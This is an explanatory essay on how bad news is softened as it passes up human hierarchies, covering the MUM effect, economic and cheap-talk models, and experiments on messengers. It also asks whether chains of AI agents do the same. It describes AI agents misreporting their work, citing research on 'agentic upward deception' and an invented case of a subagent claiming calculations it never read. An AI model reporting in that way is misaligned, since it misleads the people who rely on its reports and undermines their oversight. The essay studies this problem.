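# How bad news is softened on its way up a hierarchy, and whether layered AI agents do the same

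## What upward distortion is and how to recognise it in people and in AI agents

People tend to make bad news look better than it is when they report to a superior. They tone it down, leave parts of it out, or delay sending it. In an organisation with several levels, the person at the next level may then do the same to the already softened message. Upward distortion is any change to a report to a superior that makes the situation look different from what the sender knows. The change can also make things look worse (an officer who wants more troops has a reason to exaggerate), but the focus here is mostly on reports that make things look better.

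AI systems now write such reports too, for human users and for other AI systems. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare such a system to a subordinate who hides failures to protect their image or avoid punishment. To judge from the evidence whether the comparison holds, one needs to know what the distortion looks like.

### A bridge report in a human chain

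In this invented example, engineers on patrol inspect a road bridge that a supply convoy of heavy lorries is due to cross at six the next morning. Floodwater has washed out the footing of the east pier, and two of the four main beams have cracked. At noon the patrol leader radios her platoon commander that the bridge cannot carry vehicles, though people can cross on foot.

The platoon commander knows that his company commander chose this route. He writes that the bridge "has damage to the east pier and may not suit heavy vehicles". This is softening, because the bad news is still there but sounds less certain ("cannot" has become "may not") and less severe ("vehicles" has become "heavy vehicles").

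The company commander has a one-page form to fill in for battalion, and the form has no line for piers. She enters "inspected, light vehicles only", which contains nothing she knows to be untrue but leaves out the damage. This is an omission, because a piece of bad news is missing from a report that should contain it. Her entry also drops the platoon commander's "may". The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this second kind of loss uncertainty absorption, which means passing on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it.

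At battalion, the operations officer reads the form at four in the afternoon and sees that it conflicts with the convoy plan. He wants a second inspection before he bothers brigade with it, so he holds the form overnight. This delay counts as distortion because brigade's picture of the route differs from his during those hours. At nine, a brigade staff officer calls to ask whether the route is clear. The operations officer answers that engineers have checked it and that it is open to all traffic, which is an outright falsehood.

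The definition compares each sender's report with what that sender knew. The operations officer lied about a weight limit, but not about the washed-out pier, because nobody had told him about it. Most of the difference between what the patrol found and what the brigade commander believed arose at the two levels below the operations officer, where no one lied.

### The MUM effect

The reluctance to pass on bad news is usually called the MUM effect, a name the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gave it in 1970. MUM stands for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, describes it as the hesitation of a messenger who has to share bad news with the person for whom it is bad.

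The platoon commander's hesitation fits that description fairly well, but the MUM effect is different from upward distortion. The MUM effect concerns the messenger's reluctance, and researchers have found it between friends and between strangers, where neither person is the other's superior. It may weaken when passing on the news is the sender's job. In *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News*, Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984) had students play middle managers who were explicitly told to pass budget decisions down to supervisors, and the students mostly chose to deliver the refusals face to face. This was a small role-play about news going down a hierarchy, so it is weak evidence about how a captain writes to a colonel.

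Motives also vary. A subordinate may soften bad news out of fear for their career or because they don't want to spoil someone's evening. In Dibble's study, students imagined knowing a friend's exam result, and their reluctance to share it was much more strongly associated with fear of distressing the friend than with fear of blame.

The MUM effect involves recipient dependence, a change in what a sender reports according to who will receive it. In a 1972 experiment that Head and colleagues summarise, 85 percent of participants told a neutral third party that a message had come and whether it was good or bad, but only half passed on bad news to the person it concerned. People who change their reports in this way have no trouble understanding or remembering the news.

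### Language models, agents and why they work in layers

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as file access or web search. When the model requests a tool, the result is added to the text it is working from, and the model uses that text to choose its next step. It repeats this until it writes a final answer.

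Some systems divide the work among several agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent, or orchestrator, reads the user's question, plans the research and creates subagents, typically three to five at once. Each subagent searches on its own for one part of the question and returns its findings. The orchestrator then decides whether it needs more, and when it has enough it passes the material on for a final answer with citations.

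Researchers also study a simpler arrangement, the relay chain, in which each model in a series receives only the previous model's message. Each handover is called a hop. An orchestrator with five subagents is shaped more like a tree, but any single fact still passes along a chain, from a document to a subagent, then to the orchestrator and then to the user.

A brigade commander with dozens of patrols out doesn't have enough attention to read every log, so somebody has to condense them. A single AI agent is limited by its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens in its context grows. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' design, in which every token can attend to every other. This makes n² pairs for n tokens,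 so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of pairs the model has to process. Another reason it gives is that training data contain more short sequences than long ones. The decline is gradual and is smaller in some models, but Anthropic reports it across all of them and compares it with the limits of human working memory.

Layered agents need summaries, so a subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return only 1,000 to 2,000. Developers accept this because the arrangement works. On Anthropic's own internal research test, a multi-agent system beat a single agent by 90.2 percent. But Anthropic also refers to a "game of telephone" between subagents and the orchestrator, and it warns that when agents summarise their own long conversations, too much compression can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

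### The same report through agents

Suppose now the patrol files its report with photographs and a spreadsheet of load calculations, and brigade staff ask an agent system whether the route is fit for the convoy. The orchestrator creates subagents for fuel, weather and the road. The road subagent reads the patrol's text but gets an error when it tries to open the spreadsheet. It returns a paragraph that mentions "structural concerns" at the bridge and says "load calculations indicate reduced capacity".

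The first phrase is softening, and the second is false because the subagent never read any calculations. Guo and colleagues use the term "agentic upward deception" for a final report that shows more success than the agent's record of actions supports.

The orchestrator combines three paragraphs, two of them positive, and lists the bridge under "points to monitor". Another model shortens the result to a few lines for the commander: route viable, fuel in place, dry until noon, minor infrastructure points to monitor. This version no longer mentions the bridge. Agents can also delay bad news without anything like reluctance. In the system that Anthropic built, the lead agent waited for a whole set of subagents to finish before it went on. In such a system, a finding about a bridge would not be acted on until the weather search was done.

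The commander ends up with the same false belief as in the human version, but researchers can keep a record of every message in the agent system. They can't directly check what the operations officer knew at nine o'clock, whereas they can compare the text a model was given with what it wrote. This is an imperfect substitute for checking what the model knew, because a model may fail to recall a line deep in a long context. Still, it lets researchers study distortion without first deciding what a language model can be said to know.

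### Loss without any preference for good news

The commander could have received the same few lines even without any softening, because a subagent told to "check the road" might look into the surface and never open the bridge file. Anthropic found that vague instructions from the lead agent sent subagents astray. When asked to research the semiconductor shortage, one explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

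Random loss is information dropping out in transmission regardless of whether it is good or bad news. Directional bias is loss or change that favours one kind of news. *A Theoretical Study of Organizational Performance Under Information Distortion*, which models an organisation carrying out a radar-detection task, distinguishes five sources of distortion that can arise without anyone preferring good news: missing information, incorrect information, unavailable members, breakdowns in communication channels and turnover.

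A chain of command can mislead a commander even if it loses reports at random. Suppose a chain receives 200 bridge reports, 190 of sound bridges and 10 of unusable ones, and loses one in ten whatever the content. On average it loses 19 reports of sound bridges and one of an unusable bridge. Without a report, the commander assumes that a bridge stands, as the map shows. The 19 missing reports therefore do no harm, but without the one missing warning, the commander sends a convoy to a bridge that cannot hold it. Every harmful error is optimistic, even though the chain has no bias.

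An inquiry that works backwards from the wrecked convoy will find a lost warning whether people softened their reports or a message went missing by accident, so the lost warning alone cannot show which happened. The difference matters because encouraging officers to be candid does not prevent messages from being lost by accident.

### Distortion without intent

A real bias towards good news can arise without anyone wanting it. *The Dark Side of Organizations and a Method to Reveal It*, by Bella, King and Kailin, describes a 1979 model that grew out of the frustrations of professionals who assessed environmental consequences. In its imagined example, a report omits adverse findings and someone asks people at each level why. The higher-level manager says he decided on the best information he had. The midlevel manager says, "I can't pass everything up to them", and that it seemed right to have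 the finding checked again. The technologist had other tasks and deadlines, and the person who made the finding worked on only one part of the project and handed that part in.

Each answer is reasonable, but the finding is still missing. Bella and colleagues wrote the answers themselves to illustrate a mechanism, not to document a case, although they report that practitioners from a wide range of disciplines reviewed the sketch behind them. They add that such distortion need not correct itself, because nothing inside the organisation counteracts it when the organisation benefits and outsiders bear the harm.

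The same caution applies to software, where intent is even harder to pin down. Guo and colleagues use "deception" for any case where the agent's final report indicates that the task succeeded but the record of its actions indicates that it failed. They say explicitly that they do not mean a maliciously learned policy. Under their rules, an agent that makes up data and discloses that it did so counts as honest. Their definition is also narrower than upward distortion because it depends on whether a task succeeded or failed. A subagent that read every file and then wrote "structural concerns" for "cannot carry vehicles" would have distorted the report without necessarily meeting their definition.

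### Three tests

Laboratory studies of students, inquiries into accidents and experiments on chains of language models measure different things, but we can compare them by asking whether the change in a report favours good news, whether the change depends on who receives the report, and whether it grows with the number of layers.

To test whether a chain favours good news, an experimenter can write two bridge reports that match in length, detail and order and differ only in the verdict, send both through the same chain, and compare what survives. Without the matched report, missing warnings are hard to interpret, because bad news often comes as an exception, a figure or a qualification, and a summary may drop those whatever they are about. The experimenter also has to count changes that make the news worse. If a model turns "may" into "cannot" as often as it turns "cannot" into "may", it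 misstates certainty but doesn't lean towards good or bad news.

The test for recipient dependence keeps the findings fixed and changes the recipient, for example from the brigade commander to a fellow engineer or a maintenance log. A shorter version for the commander is a distortion only if it would leave the commander with a different view of whether lorries can cross. The comparison separates adjustment to the recipient from plain optimism, since a lieutenant who sincerely believes that the bridge will hold will say so to everybody. It is much easier to run on a model than on people, because an experimenter can change the one line of instructions that names the recipient and repeat the trial hundreds of times.

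The effect of layers is the easiest to misread. Longer chains usually compress more, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of handovers has to hold the length of the final report constant. Loss may build up at every hop, or the first summary may remove most of the detail and leave later models little to cut. Loss that grows with each hop does not show softening, because random loss accumulates too. To detect softening, the experimenter needs to measure the gap between the matched good-news and bad-news reports after one, two and three hops, and check whether it widens.

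## Theoretical models of how distortion grows with each layer

Since at least the 1960s, economists and organisation theorists have modelled how distortion grows as bad news moves up a hierarchy, and they disagree about how much the number of layers matters. In some models, every layer removes a share of the bad news, so very little reaches the top of a deep hierarchy. In others, the first sender causes most of the distortion and later layers add little.

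### Losses that multiply

The economist Gordon Tullock gave an early version of the argument that distortion multiplies with each layer in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). He called the problem "whispering down the lane", after the children's game also known as telephone. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, he holds that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. His claim about the length of the chain would be wrong if a message of fixed complexity arrived in the same condition after six handovers as after two. According to Mises Wire, Tullock also objected that the usual view of a hierarchy ignores whether officials have any incentive to pass on the best information. In that view, each rank picks out the most important information and passes it up, until a president reads a two-page memo that condenses the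 work of hundreds of thousands of intelligence staff.

Anthony Downs, also an economist, worked out the motives in more detail in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964). He assumes that officials pursue their goals rationally and act out of self-interest at least part of the time. They depend on their superiors for promotion, handling information takes time and effort, and nobody can absorb all of it. He concludes that officials inevitably distort what they pass up, and that under many common conditions the distortions "become cumulative rather than self-correcting" as levels are added. The people at the top of a tall hierarchy may then have a picture that is too optimistic and reflects their own preconceptions.

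Downs had about 1,500 words for his hypotheses, so the paper doesn't list those common conditions, but he gave the full argument in a book, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). The Nautilus Institute, a security think tank, cites his proposition that if many officials in turn each condense a report a little, the final version differs greatly from the original, even if none of them acts out of self-interest.

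Downs predicts that reports reaching the top will drift both towards good news and towards what the superior already believes. If they drift towards good news, a brigade commander will hear that the bridge is sound whatever she hopes for. If they drift towards what she already believes, a commander who wants to cancel the convoy will hear that the bridge is worse than it is. An experimenter could separate the two effects by changing what the superior is known to want. If good and bad reports survived equally well at every level, Downs would be wrong about the direction, although Tullock could still be right about the noise. Albert Breton makes a prediction like Downs's but bases it on a different motive. He argues that bureaucrats who want their bureau to grow withhold or alter information so that those above form a "good" image of them.

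*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models how losses compound across the levels of a firm. Williamson assumes that each level carries out only a fraction of what the level above intends, and that this fraction is the same at every level. If it is 0.9, three levels leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of the original intention. He used this to explain why firms stop growing, since every new level adds workers but weakens control over all of them. His model covers intentions passed down a hierarchy, so applying it to reports passed up goes beyond what he modeled.

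The assumption of a constant fraction is the weak point. Calvo and colleagues showed that loss of control need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when their supervisors are watching, so the fraction depends on how supervision works. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, simulated organisations in which the quality of communication changes over time. They conjecture that every hierarchy eventually becomes permanently uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. But they find the same for organisations without a hierarchy, so depth may matter less than Williamson's model implies.

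Measuring a fraction that rises with depth would directly refute Williamson. Data on firms are a much less specific test. Canbäck's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002) tested Williamson's wider proposition that four interrelated factors limit firm size. Distorted communication is only one of them, so firm size is weak evidence about its effect.

### Four layers that each soften one bad report in five

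Suppose patrols file 1,000 bridge reports, of which 100 are bad news. Each report passes through a platoon commander, a company commander, a battalion operations officer and a brigade staff officer. Each officer independently turns a bad report into a good one with probability 0.2 and never turns a good report into a bad one.

| Layers passed | Bad reports that arrive as bad | Reports that arrive as good | Bad news hidden among the "good" reports |
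|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 0% |
| 1 | 80 | 920 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 64 | 936 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 51 | 949 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 41 | 959 | 6.2% |

The share of bad reports that survives *n* layers is 0.8 to the power *n*. This decline is exponential, but the number of errors grows more and more slowly, which isn't quite what Tullock's phrase suggests. The platoon commanders lose 20 bad reports and the brigade staff lose only 10, because fewer reach them. Complexity does make things worse in the way he described. If a warning has two details that can each disappear independently, such as the pier and the cracked beams, both survive four layers in only 17 percent of cases.

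Before reading any reports, the brigade commander should think that a given bridge has a 10 percent chance of being unusable. A "good" report after four layers lowers that only to 6.2 percent, so she learns rather little from it. A "bad" report makes it certain that the bridge is unusable, because no layer ever turns good news into bad, and so all 41 bad reports that reach her started out as bad.

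That certainty disappears if each layer also turns one good report in a hundred into a bad one, perhaps by confusing two bridges. After four layers, about 42 true warnings arrive along with 26 false ones, so a bad report is right only 62 percent of the time. There are so many false warnings because good reports originally outnumber bad ones nine to one.

Real organisations are also unlikely to lose a fifth of their bad news at every level. The political scientist Paul Light reports in *People on People on People* (2017) that in 2002 nurses in US veterans' hospitals reported upward through nine formal layers, or nineteen counting gatekeepers such as chiefs of staff. At a loss of 20 percent per layer, 13 percent of bad news would survive nine layers and 1.4 percent would survive nineteen. For even half to survive nineteen layers, each layer could lose no more than 3.6 percent. Either the loss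 per layer is small, or people bypass the chain of command, or the layers don't act independently.

### What later layers cannot restore

Could a careful brigade staff officer repair what the company commander left out? The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that he can't if the company commander's report is all he has. Let X be the true state of the bridge, Y the company commander's report and Z what the staff officer writes after reading only Y. Then

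I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information: the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. The proof takes two lines. The information that Y and Z together carry about X can be split in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The second term on the left is the information Z adds about X for someone who already has Y. It is zero because the staff officer had no source other than Y. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y). In the worked example, the patrols' own reports carry 0.47 bits of information about each bridge. After one layer 0.33 bits remain, and after four layers 0.15.

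This is a theorem, so no observation can refute it, but its condition often fails. A staff officer with an aerial photograph has a second source and can restore what the report omitted. General knowledge helps less. An officer or a language model with expertise in flood damage may rightly read "structural concerns" as a bad sign, but if the company commander uses that phrase for both cracked beams and a loose railing, neither can tell from it which bridge has the cracked beams. The theorem also assumes that the reader can use all the information in a message. A commander with ten minutes may learn more from a good summary than from the full log, even though the log contains more information.

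Uncertainty absorption, which March and Simon described in *Organizations* (1958), occurs when people pass on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it. They trace it to the limits on how much people can process. The recipient has little means of checking the conclusion, so the person who drew it gains influence over the decision. If one engineer is 95 percent sure that a bridge will hold and another is 55 percent sure, both may report "bridge sound", and later readers can't tell the two judgments apart. This mechanism doesn't favor good news, since doubts about a bad verdict disappear as easily as doubts about a good one. March and Simon would be wrong if qualifications survived handovers as often as verdicts did. Downs adds a preference for simplicity when policies are chosen. He expects bureaus to choose policies that take less account of uncertainty than unbiased officials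 would, especially under time pressure.

### When every layer has the same habits

The worked example treats softening as a matter of chance. Suppose instead that it depends on the report, and that 20 of the 100 bad reports are worded in a way that any officer would find reassuring, while the other 80 are so blunt that nobody would change them. The platoon commanders then soften all 20, and every later officer passes on the other 80 unchanged, so 80 percent get through whether the hierarchy has one layer or nineteen.

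After one layer, 80 bad reports survive in both versions, so an experimenter has to measure at several depths to see whether the number then falls to 64, 51 and 41 or stays at 80. Most real cases probably lie in between, with some reports easier to soften than others. If each report's chance of being softened stays the same at every layer, and these chances average 20 percent across the original bad reports, the share that survives four layers must lie between 41 and 80 percent.

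A chain that uses the same language model with the same instructions at every layer is about as close as one can get to a shared disposition. Concluding that all its loss falls at the first hop requires two further assumptions. The first is that the model treats a given text the same way each time, but language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The second is that the model leaves its own output unchanged. Each layer reads the previous layer's version, so a habit of toning things down by one step can act again on text that has already been toned down: "cannot carry vehicles" becomes "may not carry vehicles", then "has structural concerns", then "monitor". In that case the loss compounds even without randomness. Researchers have passed texts along chains of models to test whether the loss stops after the first hop or compounds.

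Replacing identical models with different ones would not necessarily help in a single chain, because a warning could then be lost to any of several different blind spots. If each of four models has its own fixed blind spot covering 20 percent of bad reports, and the blind spots are unrelated, only 41 percent of warnings get past all four, the same as with the dice.

### Senders with an interest in the outcome

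The models so far assume that each layer softens reports by a fixed rule and that nobody reacts to anyone else. In practice, a commander who knows that her captains are optimists will discount what they write, and the captains will know that she does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. A sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The two prefer different actions. Sending the message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and commits nobody to anything. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

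Suppose a bridge's condition is a number between 0 (collapsed) and 1 (sound), with all values equally likely. The commander wants to set the permitted load equal to the condition. The captain who recommended the route wants it to be 0.1 higher, and the commander knows this. If the commander believed exact figures, the captain would report 0.6 for a bridge at 0.5. She would learn to subtract 0.1, he would start to report 0.7, and exact figures would never have a stable meaning.

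A coarse vocabulary can be stable. Suppose "poor" means anything below 0.3 and "fair" means anything above it. The commander sets the load at the average condition each word covers, which is 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "fair". A captain whose bridge is at 0.2 would like a load of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he honestly writes "poor". At exactly 0.3 he would like 0.4, which is equally far from both loads, so the boundary lies there.

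Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone, the sender in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, and the theorem stands. In the bridge example, a captain with a bias of 0.1 can sustain at most two words, one with a bias of 0.02 can sustain five, and one with a bias of 0.25 or more conveys nothing. With five words, the intervals have widths of 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, starting from the worst bridges. An optimistic sender's reports are therefore most precise about the worst bridges and grow vaguer as the bridges' condition improves.

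The commander in this model loses detail, but she is not fooled on average, because she correctly interprets "fair" as a wide range. This makes the model easy to test against the worked example. If superiors who know about a bias still consistently overestimate how well things are going, Sobel and Crawford's model does not describe them. The model also predicts, under some further assumptions, that the commander does better when her preferences and the captain's are closer. That prediction would fail if loyal and self-interested captains wrote equally informative reports. The model assumes that messages themselves carry no penalty, which is questionable in an army, where a false report can end a career. Exact wording doesn't matter in the model. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare prove that nothing is lost by replacing each message with the response it produces, so "may not suit heavy vehicles"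 and "cannot carry vehicles" count as the same message if the commander reacts to them in the same way.

The captain's word may have to pass through a battalion officer who has his own bias. In the example with two words, an officer who also wants the load 0.1 too high reads "poor", infers an average condition of 0.15 and would like a load of 0.25. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he passes the word on unchanged, as would ten such officers in a row. Only an officer whose bias exceeds 0.25 would upgrade "poor" to "fair", but one such officer anywhere in the chain is enough to make the word useless.

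Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) studied such chains in general in *Hierarchical cheap talk*. As long as nobody randomises, the order of the intermediaries makes no difference and adding them cannot improve communication. Their *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) shows that making one intermediary more biased in the same direction can remove possible outcomes but cannot add new ones. In the bridge example, the number of officers does no harm in itself, and the most biased officer limits how much can be communicated.

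None of these conclusions holds once people randomise between messages. An unpredictable intermediary can even improve communication, perhaps because the commander reacts less sharply to any one message and the captain has less reason to hide the truth. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which compares what enters and leaves a layer and takes the captain's message as given. Here the intermediary changes what the captain is willing to write. Ambrus and colleagues give a condition under which randomising doesn't affect outcomes, and their predictions are most testable where it holds. In that case, it would count against the model if swapping two officers changed what the commander learns.

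In *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, a related model, a sender must convince every intermediary to reach the decision-maker. The model has several equilibria, all with the same payoffs. In one, everyone persuades the person immediately above them, and in another, everyone targets the least persuadable person in the hierarchy, so the focus is again on one difficult layer.

### Two chains instead of one

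Downs thought that people at the top need extra channels, and devices that bypass the middle levels, to check how much the official channel distorts, even though these look inefficient. In the worked example, one chain of four layers loses a bad report 59 percent of the time. With two independent chains, both would lose it 35 percent of the time (0.59 × 0.59), so at least one warning would arrive in 65 percent of cases. Exceeding 95 percent would take six chains.

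If the two chains soften the same reports, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 41 percent. Two copies of one model with the same instructions may come close to this, and so may two staff officers who have both read the commander's plan. Variety is therefore useful between parallel chains, even though it does damage within a single chain. If both chains pass through the same platoon commander and separate after him, 61 percent of warnings arrive, and adding more branches cannot raise that above the 80 percent he lets through.

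These figures assume that the commander acts on any warning, even when the other chain reports a sound bridge. That rule is right only because the example has no false alarms. When senders act strategically, it also matters whom the receiver consults. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) extends Sobel and Crawford's model to several senders and requires that equilibria survive small errors in what the senders observe. The receiver still learns only part of the truth, but she does well to consult senders with small, opposing biases. For the bridge, that would mean asking both the officer who chose the route and one who would prefer another.

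### What a superior who knows the bias can correct

A commander who knows that each layer softens one bad report in five can correct her totals. If 41 bad reports arrive, she divides by 0.41, the share that reaches her unsoftened, and concludes that about 100 bridges are unusable. She still can't tell which of the other 959 reports conceal the remaining 59, because they all look the same to her, and the data-processing inequality rules out any way of sorting them from the reports alone.

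Some distortions are fully reversible. If a platoon commander always writes "may not" when he means "cannot", and never uses "may not" for anything else, a superior who knows this can recover exactly what he meant, despite the softer wording. If he also writes "may not" when he is unsure, the superior can no longer tell which he means.

Knowing the odds also helps in deciding whether to inspect again. If a bridge reported as "good" has a 6.2 percent chance of being unusable, another patrol is worth sending whenever losing a convoy would be more than about 16 times as bad as the burden of the inspection. After a single layer, the risk is 2.2 percent and the threshold is about 46 times.

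All of this depends on knowing the rate, which can't be worked out from the reports alone. Forty-one bad reports could mean 100 unusable bridges, with each layer softening 20 percent of the bad reports it receives, or about 62 unusable bridges, with each layer softening 10 percent. To find out which, the commander has to reinspect some of the bridges that her staff reported as sound. The rate is easier to measure in a chain of identical AI models, because a developer can repeatedly send test reports with known answers through it. The estimate holds only while the model and its instructions stay the same, and replacing the model changes every layer at once.

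## Experiments and surveys on people who report to superiors

A commander can correct for softened reports only if she knows how often her staff soften them, and research on people doesn't provide that rate. Experiments show that people hold back bad news from the person it concerns. Interviews and questionnaires show that employees keep problems from their bosses, especially when they want promotion or distrust the boss. But when people retell stories to one another, the negative parts tend to survive best. These findings can all be true if people choose what to pass on according to who will hear it, and several of the studies allow a partial test of that idea.

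### A phone message for Glenn Lester

In 1970, Rosen and Tesser tested whether people hold news back simply because it is bad. Earlier experiments had left room for other explanations, such as the rewards or punishments a messenger could expect. Participants believed they had come to the laboratory to compare deodorants. During the task, an experimenter announced that another participant, Glenn Lester, should call home immediately. Some participants heard that very good news was waiting for him, and others heard that it was very bad. The experimenters then left, apparently to look for Lester, and soon afterward an assistant playing Lester walked in.

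According to Head and colleagues, 35 of the 36 participants told Lester that there was a message. Of those with good news, 82 percent told him it was good, while only 26 percent of those with bad news told him it was bad, even though he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. The percentages fit 14 of 17 people and 5 of 19, so the experiment was small, but chance would rarely produce a gap this wide. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, a consultancy's summary of this research, adds that nine people with good news gave Lester the whole message as soon as he came in, compared with two who had bad news. Both groups felt equally responsible for passing on the message, and both were confident that they had understood it.

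Almost everyone passed on the message to call home, but most people with bad news didn't tell Lester what kind of news it was. This was a mild omission because he could find out by calling. The same omission does more harm in a written report. If a battalion officer mentions "an update on the bridge", a brigade commander with forty other updates may never ask what it is.

The participants were not responsible for Lester's messages, and a sense of duty might have changed what they did. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) cites a 1971 study of people who did have that duty. Staff at an agency that gave aid to disabled people took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about a grant. Managers may behave differently. In a 1979 laboratory study by Cynthia Fisher, superiors gave feedback faster when a subordinate had done badly than when he had done well, but they made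 the bad feedback sound better than it was. Measuring only delay would have missed this distortion.

People can be quicker to share good news than bad because they are eager to share the good, not only because they are reluctant to share the bad. Separating the two requires a comparison with neutral news. Dibble had 114 participants give a stranger a high, medium or low test score, which a computer had generated at random. Delay and reluctance both rose roughly linearly as the scores fell, so people were quicker with good news and slower with bad news than with neutral news. Some of the difference between 82 and 26 percent in Lester's case may therefore reflect eagerness to share good news.

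### Sparing the recipient or protecting oneself

In a 1975 review that Head and colleagues summarise, Tesser and Rosen listed six possible reasons for keeping quiet about bad news. The messenger may feel guilty, fear being judged, have to put on a sombre mood, not want to upset the recipient, want to say what the recipient wants to hear, or follow a norm about who should deliver such news. Most later experiments have compared concern for the recipient with fear of being judged as explanations.

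In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tried to determine whether people hesitate to deliver bad news because they feel bad for the recipient or because they don't want to seem callous. Participants gave the results of what they took to be an intelligence test to a person who had supposedly excelled or failed. Half believed that the test-taker could see them, and half believed that they were out of sight. Participants who had to report a failure while visible took longest to speak, and the other three groups did not differ reliably from one another. Bond and Anderson reasoned that a messenger who truly felt bad for the test-taker would hesitate whether or not anyone was watching. They concluded that the hesitation was a display meant to avoid seeming callous.

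Dibble objects that messenger and recipient were strangers, who have less reason to care about each other's feelings. Another objection is that hiding the messenger also weakens sympathy, because people catch emotions partly from seeing each other. A 1973 experiment by Rosen and others is hard to explain with the display account for a different reason. People passed on more bad news to an attractive recipient, even though they would presumably mind an attractive person's bad opinion more.

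Dibble therefore compared friends with strangers. A messenger should worry less about their image with a close friend but care more about the friend's feelings, so the first motive predicts a shorter delay with friends and the second a longer one. In 165 pairs, messengers with bad news waited longer to share it, but whether the recipient was a friend made no detectable difference. The published version, *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), concludes that the data fit self-presentation better. That seems to favor self-presentation too much, because the two motives could also have cancelled each other out. All the participants were women, so the result may not carry over to men.

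The video recordings of these conversations are more useful for understanding reports, because they show that messengers cast doubt on the test only when the score was low. This softened the bad news by making it seem less certain, even though the score itself was unchanged. The operations officer in the bridge example did the same when he wanted a second inspection before telling brigade. Each doubt may be reasonable, but if people question only unwelcome measurements, good results go up unqualified and bad ones go up late or with a caveat.

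Dibble's 2017 experiment, in which students imagined knowing a friend's exam result, suggests that people are reluctant to share bad news out of concern for the recipient. On a seven-point scale, reluctance to tell the friend averaged 5.44 for a fail and 2.27 for a pass. With the other fears held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in fear of distressing the friend was associated with a 0.79-standard-deviation increase in reluctance. The corresponding increase was 0.12 for fear of blame, and fear of being thought badly of had no reliable association with reluctance.

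These students described their feelings, whereas Bond and Anderson timed what people did. According to The Decision Lab, Bond and Anderson had suspected that people who explain their own silence prefer to appear caring, and a questionnaire can't rule that out. In Dibble's data, whether the friend had passed or failed accounted for about 53 percent of the variation in reluctance but only 11 percent of the variation in how likely students were to share the result. Many who dreaded telling the friend apparently expected to do it anyway.

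*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes a field experiment in which researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried a message that was good or bad for the addressee and was either important or trivial. People who found the cards sent back more of the good ones, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. They had never met the addressee and could remain anonymous, so fear of the addressee's opinion is a poor explanation for the difference. The result is worrying for organisations because important bad news is what superiors most need.

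Fear of blame isn't irrational, however. ZME Science reports on eleven experiments at Harvard University in which people liked the bearers of bad news less, even when the bearers were plainly innocent. The medium may matter because of the same fear. In Sussman and Sproull's *Straight Talk* (1999), 117 participants delivered good or bad news to someone posing as a student, through one of three media. According to Dibble, those who used email gave the bad news more fully and distorted it less, presumably because they felt less threatened. But in his own exam scenario, people were about equally reluctant whether the friend asked in person, by text message or by email. He suggests that a medium may protect messengers only when they choose it themselves.

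Most of these experiments measure whether people speak and how long they take, while fewer measure the wording, which is where softening happens. In a 1960 experiment by Keith Davis and Edward Jones, participants read an abusive evaluation to the person it was about. Those who expected no later chance to explain themselves toned it down more than those who did. The psychologist Fiona Lee concluded in 1993 that people in hierarchies seldom suppress bad news completely and more often deliver it politely. If that holds for military staffs, a search for missing warnings will overlook much of the distortion, because staff will have given the warnings in gentler words.

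### Ambition, trust and the boss

Bad news can lower a friend's opinion of the person who brings it, but a boss can also withhold a promotion. The psychologist Leon Festinger argued in 1950 that ranking the members of a group is enough to restrain communication between them, especially low-status members' criticism of those above them. Three later field studies, by William Read (1962), Athanassiades (1973), and Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly (1974), support him. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites them as evidence that subordinates play down the negative when they communicate upwards.

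Read, and Roberts and O'Reilly, also studied who filters most. People appear to do so most when they want to rise and when they don't trust their supervisor, as one would expect from Downs's theory of bureaucracy. Athanassiades likewise interpreted the distortion as self-protection. But Michael Glauser's review (1984) found the evidence inconsistent, and the association with trust has more than one possible explanation. A supervisor who punishes bad news will make subordinates both distrustful and silent. Subordinates who are hiding something from a supervisor may also have good reason to avoid them.

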